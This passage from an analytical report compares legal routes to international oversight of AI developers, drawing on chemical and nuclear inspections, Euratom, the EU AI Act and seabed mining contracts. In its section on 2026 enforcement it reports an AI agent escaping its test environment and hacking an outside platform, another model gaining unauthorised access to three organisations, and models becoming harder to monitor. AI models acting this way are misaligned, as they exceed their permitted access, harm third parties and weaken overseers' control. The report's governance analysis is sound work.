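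The act also limits what inspectors can see and take. Unless the Convention requires it, they may not examine research data, patent data, prices or personnel records, and no sample may go to a laboratory outside the United States. Chemical inspectors can do their work without research data, but AI inspectors probably could not, because the code, data and test results of a training run are mostly research data. A rule against sending samples abroad would presumably also keep copies of a model in the country.

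Even if the oversight body overcomes these obstacles and orders the developer to stop, an American court might not enforce the order. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners whom the authorities had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. Texas refused in the case of José Medellín, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas, which executed him that August. The judgment bound the United States under international law, but American courts did not have to apply it unless Congress passed a statute, and the president could not require them to on his own.

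Some treaties take effect in American courts without a statute, so drafters could try to write an AI treaty that way, but that might not cover the oversight body's later decisions. In 2006 a federal appeals court treated limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide, as international commitments that it could not enforce. The parties to the ozone treaty had agreed on those limits after ratification. An AI oversight body would have to revise its technical standards often, and each revision might raise the same problem unless Congress had given a federal agency the power to adopt the revisions.

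The United States can also weaken the OPCW by not paying its dues, without refusing any inspections. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the organisation lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of missing American payments. By October the United States had paid only a fifth of the €17 million it owed for the year, according to an expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The new Director-General told staff that operational activities would pause in December. An AI oversight body that depended on the largest host state for funding would have the same weakness, so a levy on developers might be safer.

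### Safeguards at private nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reaches private nuclear companies by much the same route. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's safeguards on all their nuclear material. The state concludes an agreement with the agency, and its domestic law makes the companies keep accounts and let inspectors in. The inspectors check the accounts, measure material and install seals and cameras. They do this at Rokkasho in Japan, for example, where a private company owns the plant for reprocessing used nuclear fuel. (In the European Union, Euratom's inspectors also have powers of their own.)

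The basic agreements focus on declared material. After inspectors discovered in 1991 how much Iraq had hidden, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol that gives them wider access, often at 24 hours' notice. Each state decides whether to accept the protocol. The agency can also request a special inspection of an undeclared site. North Korea refused one in 1993 and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board could only report the case to the UN Security Council.

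The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) do not have to accept safeguards, but each has made a voluntary offer to accept some. Under the American offer, in force since 1980, the government lists civilian facilities that can be inspected, leaving out any of direct importance to national security. The IAEA chooses which of the listed plants to inspect, and it has usually chosen very few. Federal nuclear rules require a private American company to cooperate if the agency selects its plant, even though the government made the offer voluntarily.

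For AI, this division would exempt the wrong states. Most states that accepted full safeguards had no nuclear weapons programme to inspect, while the states with the most to inspect were exempt. The United States and China, the two main host states for AI, are both nuclear-weapon states and are used to this exemption. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point, warning that inspections on the IAEA model might be harder for AI.

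A stricter arrangement has a precedent. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the Soviet Union station inspectors permanently outside a missile plant in Magna, Utah, owned by the private company Hercules. American inspectors did the same at a Soviet plant in Votkinsk. Each side got something it badly wanted, and Hercules, a defence contractor, had a strong reason to keep its main customer happy. Washington and Beijing could conceivably agree to a similar exchange over AI data centres, but an international body might have little part in an agreement between two rivals.

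### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose to avoid most of these difficulties by keeping international inspectors away from the leading developers. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards, audit how well each state regulates its own companies, and certify states whose laws and enforcement met the standards. Certified states would refuse to import products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states advanced chips. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

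A developer would deal with its own national regulator. In one version of the standards, states would license frontier models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could lose its licence for renting computing power to an unlicensed developer. States without the staff for this could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, but would still impose the penalties themselves.

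This arrangement has an advantage that the chemical and nuclear systems lack. Evaluating a frontier model may reveal the methods that make it valuable, and states would worry about rivals learning them through an international inspectorate. Under certification, the national regulator acts as a "firewall" between the developer and the organisation. But the organisation then has to judge the regulator's work without seeing much of what the regulator sees. A government that wanted to be lenient with its developers might be able to satisfy the auditors with good laws that it enforces weakly.

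The model comes from other industries, where international bodies can change how companies behave without needing power over them. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how states supervise their airlines, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if that supervision falls short. Ports can detain ships from states that ignore international shipping standards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes lists of states with weak controls on money laundering.

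Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite a many thousandfold increase in passengers, but better aircraft must account for much of that improvement. They also cite a rise in the share of countries in compliance with the FATF's recommendations, from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has become less common. These figures make it plausible that certification changes laws, but they do not show that it prevents harm.

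### How certification is meant to reverse the incentive to defect

International agreements often fail when a state has to punish a violator. Punishment costs the state that imposes it, usually in lost trade, while every member shares the benefit, so each state would rather leave it to the others.

Trager and colleagues want to make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Suppose that Canada, Germany and Japan are certified and that a fourth state loses its certificate because it stopped supervising its developers. The fourth state then offers Japan cheap AI services. Under an ordinary treaty, Japan might accept and hope that Canada and Germany would punish the fourth state. Under this proposal, Japanese law already bans the import. If Japan repealed the ban, it would risk its own certificate and its access to the Canadian and German markets. Enforcement is therefore the default,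 and the members would have to agree to change the rules to avoid punishing the fourth state.

The logic is sound, but it depends on several conditions. Customs officers can stop an aircraft more easily than software, and Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further. The organisation must also be willing to withdraw a powerful member's certificate. Finally, a state must be worse off outside the organisation than inside it, which depends on which other states have joined.

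The hardest case is one in which the United States, the largest producer of frontier AI, stays out. In 2022, according to figures that Trager and colleagues reproduce, private investment in AI was about $47 billion in the United States and $13 billion in China. The American figure was more than half the total for the fifteen countries listed. The threat to withhold chips loses most of its force here, as it does in Belfield's plan, because the United States leads the existing export controls. Other states have some control over the supply, since the Netherlands provides the machines that make the most advanced chips and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. But neither government seems likely to use this control against the United States, because both rely on it for their defence.

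The import ban would hurt American developers more, because they want foreign customers. But it would also hurt the members, whose companies would have to give up many of the best models and perhaps any software written with their help. Japan would be choosing between the certified markets and American AI, rather than between the certified markets and cheap services from a small state. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade that leaves only a weaker agreement, or none. If a key state never joined, the strong version might never start.

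Because the organisation certifies states, not companies, an American developer that welcomed oversight could not get certified while its government stayed out. Its products would face the same ban as those of the most reckless company in the country. The proposal gives importing states the option of setting up separate certificates for individual companies. That would let willing developers get certified, but it would also ease the pressure on the US government to join, since the companies with the most to lose would no longer need it to.

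Certification therefore looks better suited to keeping smaller states compliant than to persuading the largest producer to join. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest starting with a few major players. If the United States were one of them, the incentives could work roughly as intended. Otherwise, the members' combined market would have to be valuable enough that American developers pressed their own government to join.

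### Inspecting a training run in California

Suppose instead that the United States has joined an AI treaty and that Congress has passed a statute modelled on the 1998 act. A developer in San Francisco is training a model in a data centre elsewhere in California, and the oversight body asks to inspect the training run. Somebody could refuse at any of six points.

1. The developer must declare the run to a federal agency, which passes the declaration to the oversight body. If it keeps quiet, it commits an offence, but the body may never find out unless an employee reports it or chip records reveal it.

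2. The body sends its request to Washington. The president can refuse on grounds of national security, and the inspection ends there. The body can complain to the other member states, which might restrict trade or go to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

3. If the president does not object, officials ask the developer for permission. It can refuse without giving a reason and without any penalty. If a cloud company runs the data centre, the officials will need that company's permission too. A refusal delays the inspection until the government gets a warrant.

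4. The government may apply for a warrant, but the act does not oblige it to, so officials could let the matter drop. If they do apply, the judge normally hears only their side. The judge must approve a routine inspection that meets the conditions in the act. An inspection based on another state's accusation needs probable cause.

5. The inspectors arrive with the warrant. The developer would now break the law by wilfully keeping them out, and California's government cannot block a federal warrant. The developer can still dispute what they may see. If the treaty does not clearly give them access to training code, data and test results, it can withhold these as research data.

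6. The body concludes that the run is dangerous and wants it stopped. Its order has no direct force in an American court unless Congress has provided for this, so a federal agency has to issue its own order. The agency might disagree with the body and refuse. If it does act, the developer can challenge the order in court, and a judge might suspend it in the meantime.

The developer's refusal in the third step is the most visible, but a determined government can overcome it with a warrant. The oversight body has no comparable way to overcome the government's refusals in the second, fourth and sixth steps. A developer with political influence in Washington may therefore protect itself better by asking the government to refuse than by invoking its constitutional rights.

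Delay may help the developer as much as a refusal would, because the training run may finish in the meantime. Congress could require the developer to pause training while a warrant application is pending. It could also leave out the national security exception, but making a reluctant president ask for the warrant would be much harder.

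## Direct powers over companies in the European treaties

In the United States, the government can protect a developer from international inspectors by not asking a judge for a warrant. Six European governments gave up this kind of discretion over their coal and steel companies in 1951 and over their nuclear operators in 1957. Each time, they signed a treaty that let a common institution give companies binding orders without needing their agreement, and they promised to help carry out those orders.

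The European Union (EU) grew out of these arrangements and now has direct powers over AI developers too. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, which have delegated no powers to the EU. Its authority over these developers depends on their wish to do business in Europe.

### Coal and steel companies under the High Authority

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded the European Coal and Steel Community. They put it under a High Authority of nine members, who could not take instructions from any government. The Authority's decisions bound companies directly, without an implementing law.

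The High Authority first needed to know what the companies were producing. The *Convention containing the Transitional Provisions*, which accompanied the treaty, required it to start using its information-gathering powers immediately. Under Article 47 it could demand figures from a company and have officials check them. On a company's premises, these officials had the same rights as the country's own tax inspectors. A company that evaded its duties could be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day's delay, according to the summary *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community, ECSC Treaty*.

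The daily penalties for delay could soon exceed the fine. For a steelmaker with an annual turnover of 365 million francs, the maximum fine was 3.65 million francs and the maximum penalty was 50,000 francs a day, so the penalties would match the fine after 73 days. A similar rule would make delay expensive for an AI developer.

The High Authority could also levy a tax on the companies of up to 1% of the average value of their output, or more with the governments' approval. The rate reached 0.9% in 1953. Because this money came from companies, the High Authority avoided the trouble that missing American payments have caused the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. One drawback of a levy on AI developers is that the oversight body's income would grow with the industry it might need to slow down.

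If a company refused to pay a fine or levy, Article 92 made the High Authority's decision enforceable in the company's home state. A national minister had an enforcement order attached to the decision, and the state could check only whether the decision was authentic. Officials then collected the money under the same national procedure as for a domestic judgment. Only the Community's Court of Justice could suspend enforcement.

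Companies could challenge decisions before this Court without asking their government to take up the case. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, did so after the High Authority ordered it to pay about 55 million lire into a scheme that shared the cost of imported scrap metal. The Court annulled the order in 1958 because the High Authority had left the calculation to two private bodies in Brussels, which had wide discretion but were not bound by the High Authority's duties, such as giving reasons. Under a similar rule, an AI oversight body could hire a private laboratory to test a model but could not let the laboratory decide whether the developer had to stop.

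### The coal crisis of 1959

The High Authority still needed the governments' approval to use its strongest powers. From 1958, oil and cheap American coal displaced European coal, and unsold stocks piled up at the mines. The High Authority wanted to declare a "manifest crisis" under Article 58, which would have let it set production quotas for individual companies and fine those that exceeded them. The declaration required the assent of the Council, where the six governments sat.

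France, West Germany and Italy opposed the quota plan, and the Council rejected it in May 1959, before any mining company had a quota to resist. The large producers preferred to manage their own mines, and Italy, which bought most of its coal abroad, had little reason to make coal scarcer. The High Authority had to settle for narrower measures, such as partly isolating the Belgian coal market.

Two decades later, the European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's tasks in 1967, used the same article for steel. It declared a manifest crisis in October 1980 with the Council's assent, then imposed quotas on steelmakers until 1988 and fined companies that exceeded them. Klöckner, a German steelmaker, challenged its quotas in court several times. The power had therefore been usable all along, but only when enough governments wanted it used. An AI treaty that made every halt order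 depend on a vote of the member states would probably also lead to long periods of inaction until the members agreed that they had a crisis.

### Inspectors in nuclear plants

The same six states left fewer decisions about nuclear energy to later votes. The *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (1957) created Euratom, whose inspectors check that holders use nuclear material only as they have declared. Operators must describe their installations to the Commission and keep records of the material they hold.

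Article 81 gives the inspectors access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. The Commission must consult a state before an inspector's first visit there, and that consultation covers all the inspector's later visits. National officials may accompany the inspectors if the state wishes, provided they do not delay the inspection.

If an operator refuses to let the inspectors in, the Commission applies to the president of the Court of Justice for an order. The president has three days to decide. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. The state's authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in.

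This avoids two of the ways the American procedure for chemical inspections can fail. The operator's government does not decide whether to apply for the order, and it has no general right to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. But it controls the police who would have to force entry. If it defied the order, the Commission could take it to court but could not send its own officers.

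The Euratom Treaty has a large exception for defence. Under Article 84, inspections may not cover material that a state is specially processing for military purposes, or has afterwards placed in a military establishment under an operational plan. France could therefore accept the treaty while it was preparing to build a bomb. The exception is workable because nuclear material passes into military use at a recognisable stage. A general-purpose AI model can serve both a hospital and an army, so a similar exception for AI could cover very little if it applied only to models with no civilian use, or nearly everything if it applied more broadly. The EU's AI Act takes the narrow approach and exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

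### When a nuclear operator breaks the rules

Article 83 lets the Commission punish operators that break the inspection rules. It lists four sanctions in order of severity:

1. a warning
2. the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical help
3. up to four months under an outside administrator or board, which the Commission and the operator's state choose together
4. the withdrawal of some or all of the operator's nuclear material.

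The last sanction is easier to justify because Euratom legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian plants, and operators only have a right to use them. An AI oversight body could gain similar power over a developer by owning advanced chips and leasing them out, but it would need an enormous budget or member states willing to buy the chips for it.

The Commission used the third sanction in 1990, when it placed ANF, a fuel manufacturer in Lingen, West Germany, under outside administration because the company had sent enriched uranium to the United States without declaring it. The Court of Justice rejected ANF's challenge in 1993. In 2006 the Commission gave British Nuclear Group Sellafield a formal warning over poor accounting for nuclear material. The British state owned that company, but Article 196 covers every undertaking in the field "whatever its public or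 private legal status".

Outside administration might suit AI better than a fine. An administrator could suspend a dangerous training run and secure the model while the rest of the company kept working. But few people could run a frontier laboratory at short notice, and the host state could veto the choice of administrator. An appeal also suspends a Euratom sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement. Drafters of an AI treaty would need to reverse that rule for halt orders.

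Under the Euratom treaty, the Commission can punish companies directly only for breaking the rules on nuclear safeguards. For other infringements, Article 145 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires the Commission to ask the member state to impose sanctions. Even in Euratom, governments delegated only the powers they thought were needed to control nuclear material.

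### The Commission's powers over AI developers

The *EU AI Act*, adopted in 2024, applies in all 27 member states without national implementing laws. Article 88 gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, "exclusive powers" to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The French government could lobby the Commission to shield Mistral AI, the best-known European developer, but could not take over the case.

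All providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

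Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in stages, starting with a request for information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. A provider that does not answer at all also risks a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

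If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, even to the source code. Procedural rules from 2026, published in EUR-Lex, let the Commission set the speed and request capacity of this access. Otherwise, a developer could technically comply while giving testers a connection too slow to use.

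The Commission can then require a provider to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it (etailment's *EU-Kommission*, 2026). It can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*). The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and it could be more than some young developers earn in a year.

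These powers are weaker than Euratom's in that the provisions on general-purpose models let the Commission examine a model and its documentation but not send inspectors into a provider's offices or data centres. The Commission could therefore learn a good deal about how a finished model behaves without being able to check how many chips the developer was using for the next one.

### How selling in Europe brings a foreign developer under the Act

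A provider is any person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Providers can be based anywhere, so a Californian company comes under the Act when it first offers a model to customers in Germany, whether through an app, a download or a connection to its servers. It must usually also appoint a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can contact.

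Neither the developer nor the United States has agreed to any particular investigation. The EU relies on its members' pooled authority over their own territory. The developer chose to enter the European market, but it cannot choose which questions the Commission asks. Unlike a coal mine in the Ruhr, it can leave the market.

In 2001 the Commission used this kind of authority to block the merger of two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, although the American authorities had already cleared it. Both companies did so much business in Europe that they gave up the merger. They could hardly have merged everywhere except in Europe, whereas an AI developer can withhold a model from Europeans and still sell it elsewhere.

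The hardest legal question is whether the Act covers models that have not been released. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore argue that the Commission has no power over testing. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house exempts it from the Act. The Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to assess risks that arise from development, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt.

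The Commission has the better argument when a model later reaches the market, because its own guidelines treat training as part of the model's lifecycle. But the exemption is hard to dispute for a model that its developer never means to sell or use in a European product. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a developer could plausibly contest that in court. Even under a broad reading, the most severe measures take a model off the European market, so they do little about a dangerous training run in California that has not yet produced anything to sell.

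### What a developer can avoid by leaving

A developer that keeps a new model out of Europe mostly avoids the Act's duties for that model. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU its new models that could process images, complaining of unpredictable regulation. It was objecting mainly to data protection law, but the case shows that a large developer can exclude Europe from a release.

If a European company builds a product on such a model anyway, the provider's obligations may shift to that company. The Commission's guidelines treat the company as the model's provider if the original developer has clearly excluded use in the EU. The company would then be responsible for a model it did not train and probably knows little about.

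A developer that leaves the EU market still owes any fine for what it did while it was there. But the Commission can collect only from assets that national authorities in the EU can reach, and American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties. The Commission can therefore collect more easily from a developer with European offices and bank accounts than from one that sells online from abroad.

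The value of a developer's European business limits how much pressure the EU can apply. Suppose the developer with €20 billion in turnover earns €3 billion of it in the EU. It would probably pay a €600 million fine and stay. But if the Commission ordered it to give up its most profitable line of research worldwide, leaving might cost less than obeying. The EU can therefore use market access effectively to require testing, reporting and safety measures, which cost little compared with European sales. It has less power to halt a project that a developer expects to be worth more than all of those sales.

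### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to the news site Arab48.

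The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may wrongly suggest that answering was optional. A company may ignore a simple request about an AI system that the AI Office supervises, and risks a fine only if it responds with incorrect information. Under the Act, however, the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply" the information requested.

The first serious dispute concerns two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises.

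Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent both companies more questions in early November (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the questions covered how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

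The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would directly test the research exemption. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not fined either company.

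The record so far suggests that large American developers will answer compulsory questions from an authority that their own government never accepted. It is not yet clear whether they would hand over source code or withdraw a model. The EU has imposed heavy fines on American technology companies under other laws, including one of €890 million on Google in July 2026, so developers have reason to take the threat of fines seriously. But President Trump accuses the EU of using such laws to target American companies, and a formal case could become a trade dispute.

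The Commission also depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is building its own secure test environments. Forty of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Forty people may be enough to question a handful of frontier developers, but hardly enough to evaluate every new model they release.

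### What a worldwide body would lack

Because there were only six founding members, they could strike a bargain that gave each of them something. France wanted a secure supply of German coal and some control over the industry that had armed Germany. West Germany wanted to end Allied controls on the Ruhr. Both preferred a common authority to leaving the other in charge. The United States and China might come to see each other's AI developers in a similar way, but a worldwide treaty would also have to satisfy many governments with no developers of their own.

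States that joined later had to accept the existing institutions. By 2024 the EU could adopt the AI Act by majority vote, so the Act would have bound even a government that voted against it. A new worldwide body would probably begin with unanimous agreement, which would give every important host state a chance to weaken the body's powers before it is created.

Governments could still withdraw. Britain left Euratom in 2020, and its national nuclear regulator took over inspecting British plants. The operators had no say in this either. A powerful host state could free its developers from an oversight body in the same way.

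The shared court would be especially difficult to reproduce. The Court of Justice can approve an inspection, hear a company's complaint and settle what the law means, and national courts normally follow its rulings. The International Court of Justice could not take on this role because it is closed to companies. An AI treaty could create a court open to developers and require members to enforce that court's decisions, as Article 92 of the coal and steel treaty did. The United States would then have to give those decisions more force in its own courts than it gave the International Court of Justice's judgment in the Medellín case.

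A worldwide body would also have no market of its own, so it would have to persuade its members to close theirs to a developer that disobeyed, much as certified states would under the import rules that Trager and colleagues propose. The European Commission can close the EU market by its own decision, because the member states have given up separate control over who may sell general-purpose models on their territory. If the United States stayed outside the body, an American developer shut out of the members' markets would still have its large home market, and the US government might retaliate on its behalf.

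## Contracts with an international authority in seabed mining

The European Commission can pressure AI developers because they want to sell in Europe. The International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body in Kingston, Jamaica, controls only permission to explore and mine the deep ocean floor, which is much narrower than access to the European market. But it probably has more legal authority over private companies than any other worldwide body.

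The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which it calls the Area, to be the common heritage of humankind. The Area makes up about half of the ocean floor, and parts of it hold nodules containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. About 170 states have joined the Convention, and their companies may explore or mine the Area only under a contract with the International Seabed Authority. A company that signs one accepts the Authority's rules, its inspectors and the jurisdiction of an international court.

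A company whose subsidiaries have consented to the Authority's jurisdiction by contract can still try to mine outside it. Two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, have contracts with the Authority, but since 2025 a third has been asking the United States, which never joined the Convention, for permission to mine without such a contract.

### From a sponsoring state to a contract

A company first needs a sponsoring state, a member of the Convention that vouches for it and must supervise it. Under Article 153, this is normally the company's state of nationality. If another member state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too. State-owned enterprises can apply in the same way.

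The Metals Company's two contractors are Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which Naoero sponsors, and Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), which Tonga sponsors. An ordinary applicant must propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority reserves half of it for its own future mining company or for developing countries and the companies they sponsor. This gave the Canadian firm a good reason to seek sponsors in the Pacific, and NORI and TOML both obtained reserved areas. Canada, where their parent is incorporated, did not also have to sponsor them.

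The company then submits a plan of work. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a committee of experts, examines the plan and the company's finances and technical ability. The 36 states on the Council decide whether to approve the plan. Under Annex III of the Convention, every applicant must accept the Authority's control of its activities and treat the decisions of the Authority's organs as enforceable, so the company agrees to some rules before they are written.

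The contract NORI signed on 22 July 2011 gave it the exclusive right to explore for 15 years in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. NORI's and TOML's contracts each cover about 75,000 square kilometres, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*. The Authority can ask contractors for more information and send inspectors aboard their ships.

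An exploration contract does not allow commercial mining, and the Authority has been drafting the rules for that since 2014. To speed this up, Nauru (now Naoero) invoked a provision in 2021 that gave the Council two years to finish the rules, but the Council missed the deadline. By July 2026 the Authority had issued no contracts for commercial mining. It had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026).

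### Who can sue whom

The Seabed Disputes Chamber consists of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. Article 187 of the Convention lists the disputes it can hear, and Article 188 provides some alternatives.

| Parties | Subject | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Two member states | What the seabed rules mean | The Chamber, or a smaller panel of judges on request |
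| A member state and the Authority | A breach of the rules or an excess of powers | The Chamber |
| A contractor and the Authority | What their contract means | The Chamber, or commercial arbitrators if either side asks |
| A contractor and the Authority | Conduct that harms the other side's interests | The Chamber |
| A sponsored applicant and the Authority | A refused contract, or a legal problem in the negotiations | The Chamber |
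| A sponsored company and the Authority | Compensation for the Authority's wrongful acts | The Chamber |

A company can thus sue the Authority in its own name, and the Authority can sue the company. The company does not need its sponsoring state to bring the case, though the state has the right to make statements in it. MIRI's draft treaty denies AI developers this kind of access. The seabed rules do not extend it to outsiders such as fishing crews or environmental groups, so an AI court on the same model would be closed to people whom a developer's system had harmed.

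Suppose NORI and the Authority disagreed about how much the contract required NORI to spend on surveys. Either could insist on commercial arbitration, unless they had agreed otherwise. If the answer depended on what the Convention meant, the arbitrators would have to refer that question to the Chamber and then decide the case in line with its ruling. An AI body could divide disputes the same way, with arbitrators settling disputes over the bill for safety tests and one court deciding what a safety standard meant.

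Article 189 limits the Chamber's power over the Authority. According to the Chamber's order in ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the judges may not replace the Authority's discretion with their own or declare its rules invalid. They can decide whether the Authority has misused its powers, or has applied a rule to a contractor in a way that violates the contract or the Convention. A similar limit for AI would let technical staff decide how dangerous a model was, but a developer could still complain that the staff had ignored its evidence.

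### Penalties and enforcement

Under Annex III, Article 18, the Authority can suspend or end a contractor's rights only if the contractor has ignored warnings and committed "serious, persistent and wilful violations" of the basic terms of its contract or the seabed rules, or if it has disobeyed a final binding decision in a dispute. For lesser violations, or instead of suspension, the Authority can impose a fine proportionate to the violation.

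The Authority must give the contractor a reasonable chance to go to court before carrying out any of these penalties. The exception is emergency orders, which let the Council suspend operations at once to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. A contract with an AI developer could treat halt orders the same way.

Annex VI, Article 39 makes the Chamber's decisions enforceable in every member state "in the same manner as judgments or orders of the highest court" of that state. If a contractor refused to pay, the Authority could ask the courts of any member state where the contractor had assets to seize them. This wording is much stronger than that of any provision for enforcing judgments of the International Court of Justice. In the US Supreme Court's Medellín case, Justice John Paul Stevens quoted Article 39 as an example of how a treaty could make an international decision enforceable.

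Nobody has yet tried to use Article 39 against a contractor, because the Chamber has never given a final judgment in a contractor's case. No contractor had brought a case before June 2026.

### What a sponsoring state owes

Before NORI got its contract, Nauru worried that it might be unable to pay for the damage from a mining accident. At Nauru's suggestion, the Authority's Council asked the Chamber what legal obligations sponsoring states had. The judges answered unanimously in February 2011 in the advisory opinion *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*.

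The Seabed Disputes Chamber held that a sponsoring state must do its best to make its contractor comply, which lawyers call a duty of due diligence, but does not guarantee the contractor's behaviour. The state needs laws and officials for this and cannot rely only on a private agreement with the company. It also has separate duties, such as taking a precautionary approach and requiring that environmental effects be assessed.

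The state is liable for damage its contractor causes only if the state failed in its own duties and that failure contributed to the damage. A state with good laws and real supervision therefore owes nothing, even if its contractor goes bankrupt. The judges saw that victims might then get no compensation and suggested that the Authority consider setting up a fund.

The opinion also held that poor states generally have the same obligations as rich ones. The judges feared that companies would otherwise set up in states with weak rules, which they called sponsoring states "of convenience". An AI treaty would need a similar rule to stop developers from choosing a host state for its leniency. But some states may lack the means to meet these obligations. Nauru had about 10,000 inhabitants when it took on supervising a mining operation thousands of kilometres away. The United States and China have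 far more capacity to supervise their AI developers, so the main doubt is whether they would want to.

### The Metals Company's application in Washington

The United States helped negotiate the Convention, but President Ronald Reagan rejected its seabed rules in 1982, partly because they would have made companies share mining technology. In 1994 other governments agreed to drop this requirement and make the rules friendlier to private investment, but the US Senate still never approved the Convention. Countries that soften an AI treaty to attract the largest host state also risk making concessions without getting that state to join.

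Congress had already passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980 as a temporary framework while the negotiations continued. According to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026), the US government asserts under this act that its citizens may mine in international waters as a freedom of the high seas. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a federal agency, issues the permits.

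On 24 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up these permits. Within days The Metals Company's American subsidiary, TMC USA, applied to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. A NOAA rule of 21 January 2026 let companies apply for exploration and mining together, and TMC USA did so the next day, for about 65,000 square kilometres. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) points out that part of this area overlaps with NORI's and TOML's areas. The Metals Company is therefore seeking rights to some of the same nodules under two legal systems.

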